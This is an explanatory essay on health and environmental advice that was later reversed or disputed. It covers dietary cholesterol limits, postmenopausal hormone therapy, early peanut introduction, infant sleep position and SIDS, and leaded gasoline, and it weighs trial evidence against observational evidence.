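The advice gradually expanded from patients to the general public. In 1987 a federal panel issued guidelines for Americans at high risk of heart disease. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Cholesterol Cut Even if Disease Risk Is Low* reported that the panel later extended its dietary advice to low-risk adults and to children over two. By 2000 the federal dietary guidelines included the 300 mg limit.

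Klein found that the committee behind the 2005 edition kept the 300 mg limit without explaining why. Food labels had used that figure as the recommended daily maximum since 1995, so changing the advice would have meant changing the labels. The committee's model diets for people who needed 2,800 kcal or more contained 310 to 319 mg, slightly over the limit.

Britain, Canada and Australia set no numerical limit on dietary cholesterol. Officials generally accepted that it raised blood cholesterol a little, but thought saturated fat mattered more. The same foods tend to contain both, so people who cut down on saturated fat would usually eat less cholesterol anyway. These countries mostly agreed with the United States about the facts but disagreed about whether a separate limit was useful.

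The US Institute of Medicine also declined to set a limit, but it did so out of greater concern, because it thought every additional milligram of cholesterol added some risk. It reviewed 50 feeding studies and found that blood cholesterol rose steadily with cholesterol intake, with no identifiable safe level. It therefore advised people to eat as little cholesterol as they could while still getting enough nutrients.

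### "Not shown" and "shown not"

The wordings below come from the federal guidelines, Klein, Eckel (2013, *2013 AHA/ACC Lifestyle Management Guideline*), CNN (2015), the American Heart Association's *Here's the latest on dietary cholesterol and how it fits in* (2023), and Lichtenstein, Khera and colleagues (2026, *2026 Dietary Guidance to Improve Cardiovascular Health*).

| Date | Body | Position on dietary cholesterol |
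|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Institute of Medicine | As low as possible in a nutritionally adequate diet |
| 2010 | Federal guidelines | No more than 300 mg a day |
| 2013 | Heart association and American College of Cardiology | Insufficient evidence to determine whether eating less lowers LDL |
| February 2015 | Federal advisory committee | "No appreciable relationship" with blood cholesterol |
| January 2016 | Final 2015–2020 federal guidelines | No number, but as little as possible within a healthy diet |
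| 2019 | Heart association | Studies have generally not supported a link with cardiovascular risk |
| 2020 | Federal guidelines | As low as possible without compromising nutrition |
| March 2026 | Heart association | "No longer a primary target" for most people |

The 2015 advisory committee's conclusion was much stronger than the 2013 review's, though the committee described the two as consistent. The 2013 reviewers couldn't tell whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL, while the committee reported that there was no relationship large enough to matter. Tom Brenna, a committee member, took a third position in Newswise's *Dietary guidelines committee member explains value of certain cholesterols*, where he described the evidence for a relationship as weak.

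Suppose that a rise of 5 mg/dL in LDL is enough to worry about. A small trial of people who eat more cholesterol finds that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 mg/dL to a rise of 6, which neither shows harm nor rules it out. A larger trial narrows the range to between a fall of 1 and a rise of 2, which rules out a rise of 5. Both trials might report "no significant difference", but only the larger one gives people a good reason to stop worrying.

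When a committee reports an unproven effect as one that has been ruled out, readers can no longer tell which of these situations applies. If a better study later finds a small effect, they may also see a reversal where there isn't one, because the new finding contradicts the committee's summary but not the studies behind it.

The feeding experiments had found a small average rise in blood cholesterol, which neither the 2013 nor the 2015 wording fits well. *The 2015 Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee Report Concerning Dietary Cholesterol* (2015) objected that the committee's statement was too general, because dietary cholesterol may be riskier for people with diabetes and for hyper-responders.

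In October 2015 the American College of Cardiology (2015) complained that the committee had misrepresented its position. It asked the government to keep telling people that eating less than 300 mg a day can help maintain normal blood cholesterol. This request is hard to reconcile with its own 2013 review, which found too little evidence to determine whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL. If so, there was also too little evidence to show that staying under 300 mg helps.

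The final guidelines dropped the daily limit but kept the advice to eat little cholesterol, in nearly the same words the Institute of Medicine had used. Both sides declared victory, each describing only half of what had happened. The Physicians Committee, a campaigning group of doctors, announced that the guidelines had strengthened their warnings about cholesterol. The egg industry, in Prepared Foods' *Evolution of Eggs and Cholesterol* (2016), welcomed the end of the limit.

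The Physicians Committee also blamed industry money for the advisory committee's proposal and demanded an investigation. Industry funding is common in this field and deserves scrutiny. But several other countries had had no limit on dietary cholesterol for years, so an advisory committee could easily have decided to drop it without pressure from egg producers.

The same confusion came up in 2020. The next advisory committee decided it couldn't grade the evidence on dietary cholesterol and cardiovascular disease in adults, so it drew no conclusion either way. But United Egg Producers (2020) told its readers that the committee's findings "suggest no definitive relationship".

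The heart association's 2019 advisory was more careful. Medical News Today quotes its conclusion that most published observational studies "do not identify a significant positive association". That conclusion is accurate, but it is weak evidence of safety because most observational studies would miss an effect as small as the feeding studies imply.

The March 2026 wording is better because it is about priorities. Dietary cholesterol can have a small effect without being a primary target, and "for most people" allows for those who respond strongly. Lichtenstein and colleagues add that moderate egg consumption can be part of a healthy diet, and that healthy diets are usually low in cholesterol anyway because they contain little fatty meat, sausage or bacon. One of the nine writers, Kristina Petersen, had research funding from the Egg Nutrition Center and the National Cattlemen's Beef Association.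 The funding appears to have had little influence, since the statement also advises people to replace meat with beans and nuts.

### Saturated fat in 2026

When the advisory committee proposed dropping the cholesterol limit in 2015, the American Heart Association's *Q&A about federal nutrition panel's advice on dietary cholesterol* said this did not mean that reversals on fat and sugar would follow. In January 2026 the federal government partly reversed its advice on foods high in saturated fat. The new *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories, the figure in the 1977 goals, but recommended full-fat dairy and listed butter and beef tallow as cooking options. The government's scientific advisory committee had favored low-fat dairy and plant oils.

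Following all of this advice at once is possible but not easy. For someone who eats 2,000 kcal a day, the 10% limit is about 22 g of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain roughly 14 g and a tablespoon of butter another 7 g, which leaves almost nothing for meat, cheese or eggs.

The government argued that people could stay under the limit by eating fewer highly processed foods, and that scientists still need better research on which fats are best for long-term health. Supporters also point out that in some randomised trials, replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil lowered blood cholesterol without reducing deaths. This is a fair reason not to be too confident that the replacement prevents deaths, although many of the trials were too small or too short to settle the question.

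Lichtenstein and colleagues rely mainly on evidence about LDL. Clinical trials consistently show that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowers LDL, which is a cause of heart disease. There is strong evidence that replacing butter with plant oils lowers LDL, and more limited evidence that it reduces heart disease. Replacing beef tallow with plant oils lowers LDL too. This is a good reason not to promote butter and tallow, even if the effect on deaths remains uncertain.

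The evidence on dairy is less clear. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite one review that linked some diets containing low-fat dairy to lower cardiovascular risk, and another that found limited evidence that higher-fat and lower-fat dairy are associated with similar risk. They concluded it would be "prudent" to keep recommending low-fat products, because replacing dairy fat with unsaturated fat improves the balance of fats in the diet.

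The heart association kept its old advice on dairy despite inconclusive evidence, whereas the federal guidelines had dropped the cholesterol limit because the evidence didn't support a specific one. Either choice can be sensible, but a committee should explain whether it keeps or drops existing advice when the evidence is unclear, and why. The case against butter is stronger than the case against full-fat yogurt, and advice that treats them alike could lead to another apparent reversal.

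### Confusion and trust

Some of those involved in the 2015 dispute worried that the public would misunderstand it. In Newswise, Brenna complained of "tremendous confusion in the popular press" between cholesterol in food and cholesterol in the blood. The American College of Cardiology warned that misunderstandings of the committee's report were likely to encourage risky food choices.

Open disagreement between official bodies may also damage their standing. Hegsted recalls that after the Food and Nutrition Board contradicted the federal guidelines in 1980, Jim Turner, who represented the board's own consumer panel, told Congress that the report had failed to reduce confusion about diet and that the board's prestige had slipped. But Turner had earlier asked the USDA not to fund the board's work on the subject, so this was an opponent's judgement and not a measure of public trust.

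## Hormone therapy, infant peanuts and infant sleep: medical advice overturned by different kinds of study

The US limit on dietary cholesterol probably did little harm, even though the evidence for it was weak. Three other pieces of medical advice had worse results. Many doctors encouraged women to take hormones after menopause to protect their hearts. Health authorities told parents with allergies in the family not to give their children peanuts until age three. For more than 30 years, many childcare books told parents to lay babies face down to sleep. Randomised trials overturned the advice on hormones and peanuts, but doctors had strong enough evidence to drop the advice on sleep without a trial.

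### Hormones and the heart

After menopause, the ovaries make much less estrogen, which can cause hot flashes, night sweats and bone loss. Hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen. Women who still have a uterus also take a progestin, a drug that acts like the hormone progesterone, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. Hormone therapy clearly relieves hot flashes, but the claim that it also prevents heart disease was overturned.

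That claim rested mainly on observational studies. *Estrogen and coronary heart disease in women* (1991) reported that most of them found about 50% fewer coronary events, such as heart attacks, among women who took oral estrogen. However, *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) reported that five case-control studies of hospital patients had inconsistent and generally null results. Six other case-control studies, in the general population, found lower risks among estrogen users, but only one of those results was statistically significant.

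The cohort studies had also disagreed. In *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Stampfer, Colditz and colleagues recall that their 1985 report on US nurses suggested that estrogen lowered the risk of heart disease, while a simultaneous report from the Framingham Study suggested that it raised the risk. But there was a plausible mechanism for a protective effect, since estrogen lowered LDL cholesterol and raised HDL in short trials.

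Official advice was more cautious than many doctors and patients were. USPSTF's *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996), from an independent US panel on preventive care, recommended only that clinicians counsel women around menopause about the possible benefits and risks. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that in the 1990s more than a quarter of US women took estrogen, alone or with a progestin, on the assumption that it would help prevent heart disease and dementia as well as treat symptoms.

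A trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease gave an early sign of trouble. Hormones made no overall difference to their risk of heart problems, and the risk seemed to rise in the first year. Some researchers then rechecked their cohort data and found the same early rise among women with heart disease, but not among healthy women. It was still possible that hormones protected women with healthy hearts.

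### The 2002 trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, tested this. Between 1993 and 1998 it enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus, and randomly assigned them to a placebo or a daily pill of estrogen and progestin, the combination most commonly used in the country. The trial was supposed to last 8.5 years, but after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the independent board monitoring it recommended stopping because breast cancers in the hormone group had crossed a limit set in advance and the harms appeared to outweigh the benefits.

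*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported these results. The relative risks are hazard ratios, which account for when each event happened as well as whether it happened.

| Outcome | Hormones, per 10,000 women a year | Placebo, per 10,000 women a year | Relative risk (95% interval) | Interval adjusted for repeated testing |
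|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 0.85–1.97 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 0.86–2.31 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 0.99–4.56 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 0.83–1.92 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 0.32–1.24 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 0.33–1.33 |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | 0.70–1.37 |

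The absolute risks were small, although some of the relative risks sound alarming. If 1,000 women took the pill for five years, about four more would have a stroke, four more would get a clot in the lung, four more would get breast cancer, and three or four more would develop coronary heart disease. About three fewer would get colorectal cancer and two or three fewer would break a hip. The investigators also counted how many women had any of the main outcomes, including death. On that measure, the pill harmed about one extra woman in 100 over five years. A woman with severe hot flashes might reasonably accept that risk, but accepting it makes much less sense for a healthy woman who takes the pill only to prevent disease.

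The investigators tested many outcomes and looked at the data repeatedly, which made it more likely that they would find a striking result by chance. The adjusted intervals allow for this, and every one in the table includes 1, for the benefits as well as the harms. The trial therefore left some doubt about whether the pill caused heart disease. It was much stronger evidence that the pill didn't prevent 40% or 50% of heart disease, because even the adjusted interval goes no lower than 0.85.

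The trial also shows how a surrogate measure can mislead. After a year, LDL had fallen 12.7% and HDL had risen 7.3% in the hormone group relative to placebo, but more women in that group developed heart disease. The hormones probably had some other effect that outweighed the improvement in cholesterol, perhaps by making the blood clot more easily, so the result is no reason to think LDL is harmless.

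About 40% of the women in each group stopped taking their pills at some point, which would tend to hide any effect. When the investigators excluded data from more than six months after a woman departed from her assigned treatment, the relative risk for heart disease rose from 1.29 to 1.51. That comparison isn't fully randomised, but it suggests that poor adherence didn't cause the harm.

### How the cohort studies went wrong

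In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues investigated why observational studies had suggested a 40–50% reduction in heart disease when the trial found an increase. Confounding is an obvious candidate, because women who chose to take hormones for years were probably healthier, better off and more likely to see a doctor than women who didn't.

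Researchers can also start counting too late. If a cohort study enrols women who already take hormones, it misses anyone who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped or died. In the trial, 43 women on hormones developed heart disease in the first year, compared with 23 on placebo. Leaving out that year would lower the relative risk from about 1.26 to 1.14, calculated using only the number of cases and years of follow-up. So missing the early cases could hide around half of the harm, but it couldn't make hormones appear to halve the risk.

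In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalysed the data on US nurses as if they came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't and following both groups from that point. The large protective effect disappeared. They attributed most of the remaining difference between their results and those of the actual trial to the length of follow-up and to how long after menopause the women had started hormones.

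### The timing hypothesis

The women in the trial were 63 years old on average. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* points out that most were more than ten years past menopause and had no hot flashes or night sweats, whereas women usually start hormones around menopause to treat those symptoms. According to the timing hypothesis, hormones may protect the heart if women start soon after menopause, and harm it if they start much later.

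In 2002 the investigators found no noteworthy difference by age in how hormones affected the heart. Rossouw and colleagues (2007) reexamined the question in *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age*, adding data from a sister trial in which 10,739 women without a uterus took either estrogen alone or a placebo.

| Years since menopause | Relative risk of coronary heart disease | Extra cases per 10,000 women a year |
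|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.76 (0.50–1.16) | −6 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84–1.45) | 4 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03–1.58) | 17 |

If timing made no difference, a trend this strong would appear by chance in about 2% of such studies. That is suggestive but did not meet the stricter criterion that Rossouw and colleagues had set. The trend was weaker when they grouped women by age instead of by years since menopause.

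Hormones also increased the risk of stroke by about a third, regardless of how long ago menopause had been. NEJM Clinician puts this at nine extra strokes per 10,000 women a year. If both estimates are right, 10,000 women who started hormones soon after menopause would have six fewer cases of heart disease and nine more strokes each year, which is a weak reason to take hormones to prevent cardiovascular disease. Women in their fifties who took hormones had a relative risk of death of 0.70, compared with 1.14 for women in their seventies, but this trend with age wasn't statistically significant either.

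Estrogen alone and estrogen with progestin seem to have different effects. The favourable trend soon after menopause came mainly from the estrogen-alone trial. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that, over about seven years, estrogen alone made no clear difference to heart disease (hazard ratio 0.94), increased strokes (1.35) and reduced hip fractures (0.67). Over 13 years, women who had taken it got less breast cancer (0.79), whereas those who had taken the combined pill got more.

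*Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman* goes further and argues that estrogen protects the heart if women start it early, and that the progestin in the combined pill may be to blame for the worse results. This could be right, but it relies heavily on subgroups of a trial that was not designed to test it. When researchers divide the same women by age, years since menopause and type of drug, some groups will look good by luck. The US Preventive Services Task Force still recommends against hormones for preventing chronic disease in women without symptoms. Its latest review covered 20 trials and three cohort studies, according to MDedge's *Practice Alert*.

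The trial therefore reversed the belief that hormones protect older women's hearts. Later analyses refined its conclusion for women near menopause. They made harm to the heart look less likely but did not establish a benefit.

### The 2025 label change

Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 for women of all ages, including younger women with symptoms, whom the trial had hardly studied. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all estrogen drugs, even vaginal creams, which put little estrogen into the blood. By 2020, only about 2 million of the roughly 40 million US women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for hormone therapy.

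In November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would begin removing the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia (HHS 2025, *HHS Advances Women's Health*). The boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining stays on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body.

The announcement criticises the 2002 trial because the women were too old, the increase in breast cancer was not statistically significant, and the pill is no longer in common use. The criticism about age is fair for heart disease, but the one about breast cancer is weaker. The unadjusted confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.59 was borderline, and the weighted test that the monitors had chosen in advance crossed its limit. Breast cancer rates in the two groups were also similar for the first four years, so a trial that stopped after about five had little time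 to measure the later difference. A better argument for sceptics is that the relative risk was only 1.06 (0.81–1.38) among women who had never taken hormones before the trial. As for the pill, a trial of one product can't show whether a different one is dangerous or safe.

HHS also says that women who start within ten years of menopause may reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease "by as much as 50%". In the 2007 analysis, the best estimate for these women was a 24% lower risk of coronary heart disease. A 50% reduction was the most favourable end of the confidence interval, which also included a 16% increase. Strokes also went up. The announcement therefore exaggerated the benefits, although the old boxed warning had exaggerated the danger for some women.

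Doctors also disagreed about the process. HHS cites a literature review, an expert panel and a public comment period. Perrone (2025), in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, reports that some doctors supported the change while others worried that the process was flawed. Reiss (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, noted that the FDA revised the labels of three more estrogen patches in October 2026 without an advisory committee.

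The new labels are less of a reversal than the announcement implied. The FDA began with six products, according to its *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) notes that the three patches relabelled in October 2026 still carry warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer outside the boxed warning. JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's investigators, told the Associated Press that the box "scares everyone away", and that without it people may pay more attention to how the risks differ by age and health.

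Treating menopause symptoms is less controversial than using hormones to prevent disease. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) describes a growing consensus that women should get treatment for their symptoms instead of enduring them. This consensus is compatible with the 2002 trial, which tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease.

### Peanuts

In the 1990s, health authorities worried about a rise in peanut allergy. In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that infants with a family history of allergic disease should avoid peanuts until they were three. It added that pregnant and breastfeeding women with such a history might wish to avoid them too. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice about high-risk infants in 2000. The idea was that a baby's immature immune system was more likely to react badly to peanuts, but nobody had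 tested whether avoiding them prevented the allergy.

The American academy withdrew its advice in 2008. Britain withdrew its own in 2009 for lack of evidence that it helped for mothers to avoid peanuts, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. Neither withdrawal established that avoidance was harmful, so parents who had heard for a decade that peanuts were dangerous still had little reason to feed them to a baby.

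Meanwhile, researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that the British children typically avoided peanuts, while Israeli babies often ate Bamba, a puffed corn snack made with peanut butter. The two groups had similar ancestry, so genes were unlikely to explain such a large gap. But Britain and Israel differ in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't show which difference was responsible.

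Comparing families within one country wouldn't have solved the problem. Parents who follow advice to avoid peanuts often do so because allergies run in the family or because their baby already has eczema. Their children would get more allergies than other children even if avoidance made no difference.

The Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial, published in 2015, avoided this problem by randomly assigning babies to eat or avoid peanuts. It enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Before assigning them, researchers pricked each baby's skin with peanut extract and excluded 76 who developed large wheals, or raised bumps, because they were probably already allergic. Half of the rest ate peanut products at least three times a week until they were five, and half avoided them. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction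 and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a statement on the results, gives the weekly amount as 6 g of peanut protein, or about three teaspoons of peanut butter.

Doctors tested the children for peanut allergy at age five by feeding them peanut under supervision. The group sizes come from *Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy*, and the last column shows how many babies had to eat peanut to prevent one case of allergy.

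| Skin test at the start | Allergic after avoiding peanuts | Allergic after eating peanuts | Babies per allergy prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Wheal of 1–4 mm (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |
| All | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |

Overall, eating peanuts reduced the risk by 81%. The 86% quoted in some reviews applies only to babies with no wheal at the start. Among babies with a small wheal, the relative reduction was smaller, at 70%, but the absolute benefit was larger because so many of them would otherwise have become allergic. Early feeding therefore helped even babies whose immune systems had already begun to react to peanut.

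Parents knew which group their child was in, because years of eating or avoiding peanuts can't be hidden from them. This probably had little effect on the result, because the main test was whether the child reacted to peanut in front of a doctor. In a follow-up study, LEAP-On, the children were asked to stop eating peanuts for a year. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that the protection lasted, so children apparently didn't need to keep eating peanuts to stay free of the allergy.

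LEAP enrolled only high-risk babies. Another trial, Enquiring About Tolerance (EAT), enrolled 1,303 breastfed infants from the general population and introduced six foods, including peanut, at either three months or six months. Fewer children in the early group developed food allergies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fewer than half of the families in that group kept to the diet, so the trial was a poor test of the foods' effects and a better test of the advice. It suggested that asking parents to feed six allergenic foods to a three-month-old is impractical.

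In 2017 a panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases issued guidelines based on the LEAP results. Babies with severe eczema or an egg allergy should start eating peanut at four to six months, and doctors should strongly consider testing them first. Babies with milder eczema should start at around six months. Parents of other babies can introduce peanut along with other solid foods. The advice for babies without eczema goes beyond what LEAP tested, but it is reasonable because these babies are less likely to react and peanut products cost little.

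In 2025, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that diagnoses of peanut allergy in children under three at US medical practices had dropped by more than 27% after the first advice in 2015, and by more than 40% after the 2017 guidelines. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because doctors may also have changed how they diagnose allergies, and the medical records don't show what each child ate. But we'd expect such a decline if the trial was right and many parents, though not all, followed the new advice.

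### Infant sleep

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that a thorough investigation can't explain. In 1944 Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. A health campaign then told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

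It didn't last long. In 1945 the paediatrician Paul Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. The babies also moved when something blocked their breathing. He concluded that face-down babies were not suffocating, and objected that the theory made parents feel guilty. His experiment was a reasonable test of suffocation, but sleeping face down could still kill babies in some other way.

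Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced how the advice then changed in 83 books and pamphlets on infant care. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of those with a preference favoured the back or side. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share recommended the front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, the best known of them, recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock later argued that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit and might get flattened heads from always turning the same way. Other writers thought that sleeping face down reduced wind or helped babies breathe.

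Experts never fully agreed that babies should sleep on their front. Many books still favoured the side, and some warned strongly against the front. One from 1966 described front sleeping as "an American fashion" and the risk of suffocation as not remote enough to justify it. But the recommendation was influential, and its supporters had no evidence that it was safe.

Researchers began to collect such evidence in the late 1950s, when a case-control study in London recorded how babies who had died of SIDS and healthy babies slept. A similar study in Northern Ireland followed in 1970. Gilbert and colleagues used cumulative meta-analysis to see when the danger could have become clear. This method adds studies to the pooled calculation one at a time, in order of publication, to show what someone who had combined all the evidence available in a given year would have found.

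Pooling only the London and Northern Irish studies already gives an odds ratio of 2.93 (1.15–7.47) for sleeping on the front compared with the back. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that a systematic review in 1970 would have revealed the danger, but that date is slightly too early. Although the London researchers published their first paper in 1965, their figures for front and back sleeping appeared only in 1972, as a bar chart. One of them gave Gilbert's team the actual numbers decades later.

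The conclusion also depends on comparing the front with the back. If reviewers had compared the front with all other positions, they wouldn't have found a statistically significant difference until 1986. The researcher who ran the Northern Irish study doubted his own result because it was significant only for the position babies usually slept in, not the one they were found in. An honest reviewer in 1972 might therefore have called the danger probable but unproven. That should still have been enough to stop recommending the front, because no good evidence supported the advice and putting a baby on its back takes almost no effort.

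Instead, no one published another study of the question until 1986, although several groups were collecting data. A 1972 US study may have discouraged them. It found that 85% of babies who died of SIDS were on their fronts, but its lead researcher, Abraham Bergman, claimed that this was normal, though he had no data on healthy babies. SIDS deaths were rising in Britain, but officials attributed this to doctors using a new label, since SIDS had become a registrable cause of death only in 1971.

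Later studies were harder to dismiss. In Avon, in the west of England, 93% of the babies who died of SIDS between 1987 and 1989 usually slept on their fronts, compared with 58% of healthy babies. The results appeared in July 1990, and the British government started its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. As parents in many countries stopped putting babies on their fronts, SIDS fell by 50–70%. Gilbert and colleagues call this rapid decline the strongest evidence. No book in their review recommended front sleeping after 1988, but books didn't consistently recommend back sleeping, the safest position, until 1995.

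To estimate how many deaths the old advice caused, Gilbert and colleagues counted the SIDS deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991 above the rate in the year after the campaign, 0.6 per 1,000 live births. This gave 11,000 deaths, or nearly 12 a week. They estimated 50,000 or more deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are crude. They assume that sleeping position accounts for the whole decline, although parents may have changed other habits at the same time. An early review would also probably have prevented fewer deaths than the advice caused, because it would have taken years for everyone to follow new advice. But even if the true number is half the estimate, the advice caused thousands of infant deaths in England and Wales alone.

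Spock was right that back sleeping can flatten babies' heads. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that flattened heads became more common there as parents adopted back sleeping, which happened slowly because Finland had few SIDS deaths and never ran a national campaign. But a much lower risk of death matters far more than a flatter head. Even so, *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a fifth of US mothers don't put their babies to sleep on their backs. About 3,500 US babies a year still die in their sleep from SIDS, suffocation and undetermined causes.

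### When healthy people follow bad advice

The pooled odds ratio for SIDS among infants who slept face down was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues think it rose because families with a low risk of SIDS were more likely to follow whatever the current advice was, which they call the "healthy adopter" effect.

Suppose that sleeping face down makes a baby four times as likely to die, and that babies in poor families have twice the risk of babies in rich ones, whatever their sleeping position. Set the risk for a rich family's baby sleeping on its back at 1. If only rich families follow advice to put babies to sleep face down, their babies have a risk of 1 × 4 = 4, while poor families' babies, on their backs, have a risk of 2. Sleeping face down seems only twice as dangerous as sleeping on the back. If the advice is then reversed and again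 only rich families follow it, their babies have a risk of 1, while poor families' babies, now face down, have a risk of 2 × 4 = 8. Sleeping face down then seems eight times as dangerous, although it still only multiplies the risk by four.

Part of the increase could have other causes. After the campaigns, for instance, some bereaved parents may not have wanted to admit putting their baby face down. But the healthy adopter effect would also help explain why hormones looked so good. If healthier women were more likely to take them, cohort studies would show less heart disease among users even if the drugs did nothing.

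This bias was large enough to create a false benefit for hormones, so doctors needed a trial to correct the observational studies. They could rely on observational studies of infant sleep because the bias was too small to hide the danger of sleeping face down. By the time anyone might have proposed a trial of sleeping positions, it would also have been unethical to assign babies to sleep that way. With peanuts, doctors had advised avoidance mainly to families whose children were already at high risk, so the bias would have made avoidance look worse than it was. The comparison of Britain and Israel gave researchers a good idea to test, but they needed LEAP to find out whether it was right.

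Observational studies tend to make health advice look better than it is when the people who follow it are healthier to begin with. Evidence of harm from such studies therefore deserves more attention than evidence of benefit, especially when the advice was first given without a trial to support it.

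## Environmental questions: lead, forest fires and the supposed cooling consensus

Experts on pollution, forests and climate rely mainly on field measurements. Researchers could randomly assign babies to eat or avoid peanuts, but nobody can assign children to breathe leaded exhaust for ten years or keep fire out of half the forests in the American West for a century. On lead, an influential researcher used contaminated people as his standard for a natural level of lead. Foresters judged a fire policy by how much land burned over five years, although its worst effects took decades to build up. The well-known story that climate scientists stopped predicting an ice age and started predicting warming is false.

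### Kehoe and leaded gasoline

In 1921 General Motors researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. Workers in the plants that made the additive soon began to hallucinate, and some died. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. The manufacturers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger to the public.

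Robert Kehoe, a young medical researcher from Cincinnati, spoke for the industry. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed it was an actual hazard, but argued that nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) contrasts this with the proposal of a New York doctor, who wanted to keep the fuel off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. There was little evidence either way, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

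A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease, and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry. The public heard that leaded gasoline was safe, which the committee had not claimed. By the early 1970s, US gasoline contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

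The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except the one dollar a year he received from the University of Cincinnati. He argued that lead occurs naturally, that the body excretes about as much as it takes in, and that lead does harm only above a threshold. He put the threshold for young children at about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

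Lead occurs naturally, but Kehoe badly overestimated how much. He first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their blood, so he called it a normal part of the body. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested people in a Mexican village and found lead in them as well. But the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed.

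### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead contamination while using lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. His chemicals, and the soil and ice he tested, contained far more lead than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, where staff wore gowns and masks.

Suppose an ancient bone contains 0.1 units of lead and a modern one contains 10. If a dirty laboratory adds 10 units to each sample, the readings will be 10.1 and 20. A hundredfold difference then looks like a twofold one, and repeating the measurement in the same laboratory won't reveal the mistake.

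Patterson's team measured lead in dated slices of Greenland ice, mummies from before the Iron Age, and tuna from deep in the Pacific. Lead was more concentrated near the ocean's surface than in deep water, as we would expect if much of it had recently fallen from the air. Patterson estimated that Americans' bodies contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with about 1 in cities. Kehoe's estimate of a safe level, 100 micrograms per cubic metre, was 200,000 times the natural level.

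Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper. He recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. He also suggested that people had adapted to lead. Patterson answered that people had been spreading lead for only a few thousand years, too short a time to evolve a defence.

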